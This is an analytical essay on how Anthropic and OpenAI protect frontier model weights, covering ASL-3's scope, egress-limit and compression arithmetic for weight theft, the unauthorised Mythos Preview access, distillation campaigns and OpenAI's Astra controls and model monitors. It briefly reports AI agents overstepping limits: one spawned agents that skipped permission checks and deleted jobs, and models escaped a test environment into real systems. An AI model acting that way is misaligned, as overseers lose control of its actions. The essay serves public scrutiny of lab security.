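Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the standard but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It warned that its first version of the protections would "almost certainly not be perfect".

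The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table shows which attackers this covers, based on the policy text quoted in Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a critical LessWrong post.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations | Yes |
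| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with the resources of a state | No |

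The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to an insider's access rather than their skill. Linwei Ding, who worked at Google on making GPUs train and run AI models efficiently, would probably have counted as a sophisticated insider at Anthropic.

Anthropic said it left out the most capable states because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for Opus 4, since a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps beginners. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

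Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it launched Opus 4. "Internal employees" stayed on the list of attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but the amendment removed the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights. Anthropic may have checked its controls against the old wording shortly before the standard applied and found that they fell short. Or it may have meant to exclude these people all along and only clarified the wording. No public document shows which explanation is right, but the standard that took effect was weaker than the one in the previous version of the policy, dated 31 March 2025.

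The amendment also puts ASL-3 below RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. On other points Anthropic matches or exceeds SL3. It requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which is an SL3 measure, and it limits how fast data can leave its network. RAND recommends a hardware version of that limit at SL4.

Under two-person authorisation, a thief who steals one employee's account still has to fool or recruit a second person to open the weights. The control fails if colleagues approve requests without looking. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes a similar problem with a different kind of approval. Employees who check the company's coding tool's commands before they run have become less careful, because they almost never find anything malicious.

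### How an egress limit buys time

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its weights. A thief who copies the file over the network then needs at least this long:

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Stealing a 2-terabyte model file at a transfer limit of 1 megabyte a second would take 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days. The file size and the limit are assumptions, because Anthropic has not published either.

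The limit only gives the lab more time to notice a theft, so its value depends on how good the lab's monitoring is. If the lab has a 5 percent chance of detecting the transfer on any given day, it has about a 70 percent chance of detecting it within 23 days. If the daily chance is 0.1 percent, the chance over 23 days is only about 2 percent.

A smaller file takes less time to steal. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small a thief could make a model in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies commonly compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they can't go much further because the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can compress a model further, accept the damage and repair it later with more training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

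In the main experiment, the researchers compressed an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They cut the storage for each parameter from 16 bits to 1.15, about fourteenfold, though the paper reports sixteenfold. After extra training to repair the model, it scored 54.9 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same training, about what guessing would achieve, so the ability came from the compressed file and not from the extra training.

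A 7-billion-parameter model did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at about sevenfold compression, although the researchers spent much less on repairing it. They also reported that compression of up to 100-fold might be possible, based on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed close to their original values when heavily compressed. They did not test how well that compressed model worked, and they did not test any frontier model.

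The table applies the two headline figures to the 2-terabyte file, again assuming a limit of 1 megabyte a second and a 5 percent chance of detection each day.

| Compression | Time to copy the file | Chance that the lab notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 days | 70 percent |
| 16-fold | 35 hours | 7 percent |
| 100-fold | 5.6 hours | 1 percent |

Brown and colleagues calculated that compression could shorten the theft of a model from months to days. They based this on a model of 3.6 terabytes, about the size they assume for GPT-4, and did not attempt a theft. Under the assumptions most favourable to the thief, stealing the model through a service that sends users text and images would take about 118 days, or less than four days with 32-fold compression. Through a service that sends only text, the same compression would shorten the theft from about 16 years to six months.

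These calculations probably make theft look easier than it is. They assume that the thief already has unencrypted weights and that sending more data doesn't make detection more likely. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the file on the lab's machines, which the lab might notice. At 28-fold compression, the small model's score had already dropped to 48.4 percent.

The researchers also tested three defences:

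- Training the model so that its weights are harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly.
- Rearranging the weights at regular intervals without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found a way around this for a single layer of a model, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
- Hiding a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, though nobody tried to remove it on purpose.

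The researchers preferred the watermark because it is cheap and works reasonably well. However, it doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the lab can examine the stolen weights. The lab could do so if a criminal published them, but not if an intelligence service ran the model on its own machines.

Egress limits work much better for a held-back model than for one that a lab sells. Brown and colleagues assume a service with about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, so the lab cannot set a total limit below about 35 megabytes a second, and at that rate someone could copy out a 2-terabyte file in 16 hours. If only 1,000 people use a held-back model and each receives a hundred times as much text, they need 3 gigabytes a day in total. At that rate the file would take almost two years to copy, or about six weeks after 16-fold compression.

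### The dispute over cloud providers

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone with physical access to the machines. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are in those companies' data centres. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy, because its ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It is very hard to stop someone with that access from reading a machine's memory, and the data centres probably lacked most of the protections that Anthropic recommends against this.

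Habryka inferred all this from public information, such as the regions where Claude is available, and had no knowledge of Anthropic's contracts. He complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised in its policy, but he didn't think its choice was especially reckless.

Two people from Anthropic replied under the post. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where the company runs its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky answered that the threat Habryka described had been out of scope since the amendment of 14 May, because people at a cloud provider who have access to the relevant systems count as insiders. He also doubted that cloud providers have teams whose job is to steal from partners. His main worry about models at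 this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that risk.

Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected more strongly to the definition of "insiders". He and the people he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people. He estimated that on Karnofsky's reading it covers 2,000 to 3,000, some of them at companies that compete with Anthropic. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, but the policy excludes anyone with access to systems that process the weights, which is a larger group.

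Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic is well protected against partner employees who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He added that he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. If he is right, the exclusion is fairly narrow, and the dispute is about whether a data-centre technician could copy the weights, which nobody outside these companies can check.

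Security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with legitimate access, including a supplier's staff, so Karnofsky's reading is defensible. But it means Anthropic has promised nothing about cloud staff, who are among the people best placed to take its weights. If they counted as outsiders, Anthropic would have to be able to stop them. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Three months later, Anthropic repeated the old definition of a sophisticated insider in its February 2026 Risk Report without saying whether it includes partners' employees.

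### Version 3 of the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. Anthropic had summarised the old policy in 2025 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do itself. Anthropic's stated reason was that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, which makes it a collective action problem.

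When Anthropic announced its new policy, it defended its record under the old one. It wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and decides for itself whether the argument is good.

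Anthropic moved its specific security goals to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise more easily. In May 2026 it revised the roadmap to postpone a study of extremely secure research environments from 15 May to 30 September so that it could work on more immediate improvements. By October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly completed the study by building a prototype, though it had not put much work into physical security to match. It also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, because it is building more of its own.

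The roadmap's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. This is an odd target because the roadmap also describes security as only as strong as its weakest link, and the unfinished improvements could include that link. Anthropic also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No honest lab could promise more, but a statement like this commits Anthropic to little that it could fail to do.

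The safety levels have become less important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers them in an appendix of notes. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3, but it has dropped earlier versions' lists of required controls for each level because it found them too rigid.

### What the two Risk Reports admit

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports. Appendix 7.8 of the February 2026 report describes how the company protects the weights of its ASL-3 models. It lists ten controls, including the egress limits and the second person's approval. Staff devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance, and only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Other controls stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected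 area or from using a stolen password from an unapproved location.

Together, the ten controls would hinder a criminal group. Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In May 2025 the company had justified leaving out states mainly by what the model could do for them, and by February 2026 it also admitted that it could not stop them.

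Anthropic published the second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Press coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), focused on a higher rating for the risk that models pursue harmful goals and on an unreleased model called Model 2. The appendix on weight security got less attention. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a review on a security blog, Anthropic again placed sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard for protecting against them.

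Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' systems, so its statement about them is an informed opinion. The statement also makes Anthropic's own security shortfall look normal. But RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet stop the most capable states, and no lab has since publicly claimed that it can.

The blog review lists three reasons Anthropic gave for expecting the problem to get harder: it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, models improve faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes easier ways of copying a model's abilities, such as distillation. Those easier ways are still partly open. Anthropic rewrites some of a model's visible reasoning so that rivals learn less from it, but in mid-July it did this fully for only one model, Claude Fable 5, and called the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate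 attempts to get around it.

The report also describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, and it has no monitoring record showing what the agent was trying to do. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee on such clusters. An insider who knew about the gap and wanted to copy weights could have avoided drawing attention by not deleting anything.

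The public sees only part of this. The February report marks one redaction in its list of ten controls. In August, according to the blog review, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Secrecy about weak points is sensible, but it prevents the public from telling a control with serious exceptions from one with none. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* still credits the company for disclosing alarming things it did not have to, assuming it has not left out the worst.

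### The hardening effort of 2026

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The announcement came in the same month as OpenAI's security sprint, but Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the work began in early April and that most teams had met their targets by early summer. During that time, it paused most new product features, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security.

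The effort therefore began before the summer's widely reported incidents. Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It was using many more AI agents internally and adding infrastructure quickly, and it considered its new model, Mythos, capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In the same month, outsiders used Mythos Preview without permission, though they did not get its weights.

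Some of the results relate directly to the earlier promises. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, which shrinks the group of sophisticated insiders. It also set its computing clusters to block any outbound traffic that has not been approved. This is stricter than limiting the speed of outbound traffic, but it suggests that some clusters still allowed unapproved traffic by default almost a year after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

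The effort did not cover the environments in which outside partners test Anthropic's models. In July the company disclosed that models had broken into real systems from one such environment, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic's own network was not at fault, but the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in the test environment. The February report had described its approach to security as using several layers.

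### Cathedral's break-in

In early October 2026 Cathedral Systems, the security startup that OpenAI later enlisted for its own sprint, told Anthropic that it had broken into some of Anthropic's internal systems. The Washington Post made this public on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. Its researchers tried to break in themselves for several days and failed, then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports.

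The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

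Anthropic also said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had used them. It also told federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

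Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the break-in was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with normal practice. Cathedral sells cyber security to the US government and so has a commercial interest in dramatic results, while Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing and had reason to play the incident down. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software, Inc. Russia reports.

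If Anthropic's account is accurate, the break-in did not violate ASL-3, because the standard protects weights and Cathedral did not reach any. But the standard is narrow, because Anthropic made no comparable promise in it about Slack messages or meeting transcripts. Algorithmic insights leak through these, and a rival might learn more from a few months of researchers' discussions than from an old model's weights.

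### Weaker promises, probably better protection

Anthropic's promises have become weaker. It narrowed its promise about insiders a week before it had to keep it. It had also promised to hold back dangerous models until its own safeguards were adequate, whatever its competitors did. In 2026 it replaced that promise with plans it can revise.

Anthropic's wording has become clearer about states, but not about the cloud providers. Readers of the 2025 policy could think that the company left out the most capable states because its models were of little use to them, but the 2026 reports make clear that it cannot stop them. Anthropic has not replaced the original reason, however. It now considers its best models worth the effort of a well-resourced attacker, yet it still claims the level of protection it chose for Opus 4.

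Anthropic's security has probably improved, since fewer accounts can reach the model weights and its clusters block outbound traffic by default. Almost all the evidence for this comes from Anthropic. A company can tighten its controls while loosening its promises, and someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic with a held-back model should care more about the controls. But a company can let controls lapse as a deadline approaches, and a binding public promise would make that harder to do quietly.

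## Mythos Preview: a restricted model that outsiders reached

Anthropic's security standard is about theft of a model's weights, but outsiders can use a held-back model without stealing the weights. In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview this way, though Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and had already found thousands of critical flaws in the major browsers and operating systems. A criminal with such a model could attack systems before their makers knew of the weakness. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 40 technology firms and other institutions in the programme, and The Decoder's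 *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* names Apple, Amazon and Cisco among them. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class eventually, though not this one.

Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, so the danger the model posed was at least partly real. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* calls some of the announcement marketing and points out that older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly.

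Other outsiders besides the Glasswing partners were close to the model. AI developers pay data-labelling vendors to write prompts and rate a model's answers, then use the ratings in training. The vendors' workers may use a model before the public does.

### How contractors got in

Anthropic described the incident in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets software send requests to a model. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview.

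Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April. It says it contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the access route the same day. It also says nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but that time is counted from when the company learned of the problem. The model was exposed for two weeks, and the response took up less than half a percent of that time. Faster containment would barely have shortened the exposure. Earlier detection would have helped more, but Anthropic depended on someone else to tell it about the problem.

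Mythos Preview also ran on this route without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic considers the resulting risk low and reviewed the logs to check.

### One incident or two

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. The channel collects information about unreleased AI models. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to The Next Web.

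One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's online location. They based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that the hackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data.

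The group said it had given Mythos only harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware attributes this to caution, since requests about hacking might have alerted Anthropic. The group's source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment.

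The Discord group and the contractors in the Risk Report probably belong to the same case. Both accounts describe events in April that involved contractors and models besides Mythos. Bloomberg's article came 14 days after the announcement, which fits "roughly two weeks", and the outside tip could have been a reporter's question.

But some details don't match. The Risk Report describes several contractors and a flaw that yielded a key, while the April coverage describes one contractor's access and a guessed location. Fortune also wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, which is hard to reconcile with containment in 90 minutes unless Fortune was repeating what Bloomberg had learned some days earlier. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz mentions the Discord group when discussing the Risk Report, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the report and the April coverage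 describe the same incident. If there were two incidents, outsiders found two separate ways to reach the model within weeks of its announcement.

### The suspicion about China

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails against use for hacking. Later that week the Trump administration ordered the company to restrict both Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens. The order would have shut out even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew the models from everyone.

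Citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had got in, or how the White House knew.

Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised possible Chinese access when they discussed the restrictions, and that Anthropic does not offer its services in China, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. This reply is about what the government told Anthropic, so it doesn't rule out that a Chinese group had access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave a different reason for the order. He said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's guardrails and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's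 chief executive, had refused to fix it. A person close to the White House told Semafor that the warning came from Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners.

Semafor's claim remains unconfirmed, and it is unclear which model it concerns. Semafor describes the Mythos that Anthropic launched in April, while Finance.ua names its successor, Mythos 5. Nothing public connects the claim with the contractors or the Discord group. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms about two weeks after the order.

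### Using a model and copying it

Anthropic could cut off the contractors, or withdraw Mythos from every user, because they all depended on servers that it controlled. If any of them had copied the weights, neither step would have affected the copy.

The contractors could keep the model's answers but, unlike a thief with the weights, could not retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic could also limit how many requests the contractors sent and read the requests afterwards.

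A lab has no such record of what a thief does with a stolen file. A court can order people to delete their copies, but only if the lab can identify them and the court has jurisdiction over them.

Revoking a key ends the access, but the intruders keep whatever they got from the model. If they had asked Mythos for unknown flaws in widely used software, each flaw would stay useful to them until the software's makers repaired it. Two weeks with a model like this could be enough for a serious attack. But the lab can look up what the intruders asked and warn the makers of the affected software, which it cannot do after a theft of the weights.

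### Meta's LLaMA, where the weights did spread

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. RAND later counted this case as an irreversible leak.

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, all four models together take up about 235 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were sharing the files over BitTorrent. BitTorrent sends data directly between users' computers, so removing a link did not remove the copies.

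Within two weeks of the leak, programmers had the smallest model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions.

Meta and Anthropic both restricted access to their models. Meta gave each approved person a complete copy, so its restriction lasted only as long as every recipient kept the file private. Anthropic's contractors obtained a key, which worked only while Anthropic's servers accepted it.

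The LLaMA leak caused little known harm, partly because the models were weak by later standards. Meta published the next version openly that July. The leak is poor evidence of what would happen if the weights of a model such as Mythos leaked, since a thief could use the model to look for flaws in software that millions of people run.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can turn temporary access into a lasting loss for the lab, because closing the account used to collect a model's answers does not disable another model already trained on them. The Stanford researchers also used distillation when they trained LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model.

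Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese labs since February and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below come from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
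| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the customers' exchanges with those models.

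The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all supplied answers for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work, though they also saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these labs, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its figures.

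The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before it answers, because this is more useful for training than the answer alone. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which lets Claude continue from its earlier reasoning in later requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful wordings in a larger campaign.

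Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. A lab can revoke a key in seconds, but while it sells access to the public, someone with stolen credit cards and false identities can keep opening new accounts.

Holding a model back makes distilling it much harder. Anthropic says that every campaign it found targeted a generally available model and that it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities, but the model's safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American lab. Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed, and it noticed the contractors only after a tip.

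Mowshowitz considers distillation by far the most worrying use the contractors could have made of their key. A program sending one request a second for 14 days would collect about 1.2 million answers, three times Xiaomi's total. There is no public evidence that the contractors did anything like this, and traffic on that scale should be easy to find in the logs.

Even a smaller collection might have been valuable, since Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs gathered. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way.

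### Contractors and partners as part of the perimeter

Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself but left the choice of contractors largely to its vendors. About 50,000 people could use the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models, The Next Web reports. The vendors vetted them, and many had checks too weak to stop even what Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* calls a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

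From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also did not work on any traffic from the same platforms, about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of alerts. Anthropic later ran a model over all the human messages from this period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, but the company concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

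In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described in detail how it protected the weights but did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. At the time, tens of thousands of people whom it had not vetted worked on a system from which a few of them later reached its most restricted model.

Anthropic can't exclude contractors entirely, because it uses their ratings to train and test its models. It could let only a small, well-vetted group rate the held-back models, and give each contractor a key that works only for the assigned model and expires at the end of a shift. Guessing another model's location would then be useless, because the server would reject the request. An alert whenever someone used a contractor's key to try to call an unassigned model might also have exposed the April intruders on the first day. These restrictions would slow feedback on the models that Anthropic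 most needs to understand.

Partners are harder for Anthropic to control than contractors' keys. A large company in Project Glasswing has its own staff, contractors and software suppliers. Anthropic can set conditions for these people and firms, but it relies on the partner to enforce them. Anthropic can also monitor how each partner uses the model and cut off access if it sees unusual activity. But if an outsider with a partner's password asks the model to find flaws in software, the requests will look much like the work the partner was given access to do.

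## Astra and other models on hold in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but kept working on it. OpenAI went further in August 2026 by stopping some work on Astra, an unfinished model that might be able to break into well-defended systems on its own. This may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

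### The hold on Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. A second reason to slow down was that other OpenAI models had escaped a test in July and broken into Hugging Face.

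OpenAI paused the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the others continue. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI described its new controls on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, better protected environments first.

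OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. In one test, Astra had built a chain of attacks that ran commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a file. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September because it considered the safeguards sufficient. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

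Astra's weights were no less attractive to a thief after the release, because stealing them was still a way to get the abilities that OpenAI withheld from ordinary customers.

### Whom the new controls would stop

OpenAI explained what each control does but not which attackers it would stop. The answers in the table are inferences from its descriptions.

| Control | Misbehaving model | Outside thief | Insider |
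|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated workloads | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Isolated networks | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fewer standing privileges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous testing | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

Workload isolation means that code written by a model runs in a stronger sandbox, as do other untrusted code and software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output. The sandbox would therefore also confine malicious code that an outsider smuggled into a task. But an employee with permission to read the weights doesn't need to go through a sandbox.

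OpenAI uses network isolation for its riskier workloads so that an intruder who takes over one of them, or a supporting service, can't reach the internet or another internal network. This barrier hinders both an escaping model and a thief with a stolen file, since both need a way out. It would hinder an insider only if the weights are stored behind it, and OpenAI described it as protection around untrusted work, not around storage.

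A standing privilege is a permission that a person or program holds all the time, not just for one task. Reducing these privileges limits what an intruder can reach with a stolen account and what an AI agent can reach when it runs with an employee's permissions. A disloyal employee has to request access, which creates a record and gives someone the chance to refuse. This is the only one of the four controls that clearly helps against insiders. OpenAI published no figures for it, so it is unclear how many people lost permanent access.

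OpenAI is building continuous automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on these barriers. The tests can find holes that a model or a hacker might use, but they can't detect disloyalty in someone with authorised access. OpenAI is also improving its security logs, which could expose an insider if somebody reads them in time, but at Google the logs of Linwei Ding's uploads went unread for 19 months.

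OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models themselves, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Software inspects a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

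An hour may be fast enough to contain an agent that is probing a network, but a file can be stolen in less time. A 2-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the lab capped outgoing data at 1 megabyte a second, less than 0.2 percent of the file would leave in an hour. This kind of monitoring therefore protects the weights only if the lab also limits outgoing traffic. It would also miss a person who copies files by hand, because there is no model reasoning to inspect.

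### What OpenAI did not publish about the weights

OpenAI's account of 18 August doesn't mention model weights. The announcement of 7 August had promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" without explaining them, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds only that the company was "further controlling access to model weights". OpenAI didn't say in any of these posts how many people can reach Astra's weights, whether a second person has to approve access, how many copies exist, or which companies' data centres hold them. Some secrecy is reasonable, but Anthropic published a list of ten weight controls with a redaction, so a lab can reveal more than OpenAI did.

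*Path to Astra* says the model could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people use it or if it takes unauthorised actions by itself. It doesn't mention theft, although theft would defeat most of the protection against misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. Those refusals offer little protection against a thief, who can retrain the model to comply.

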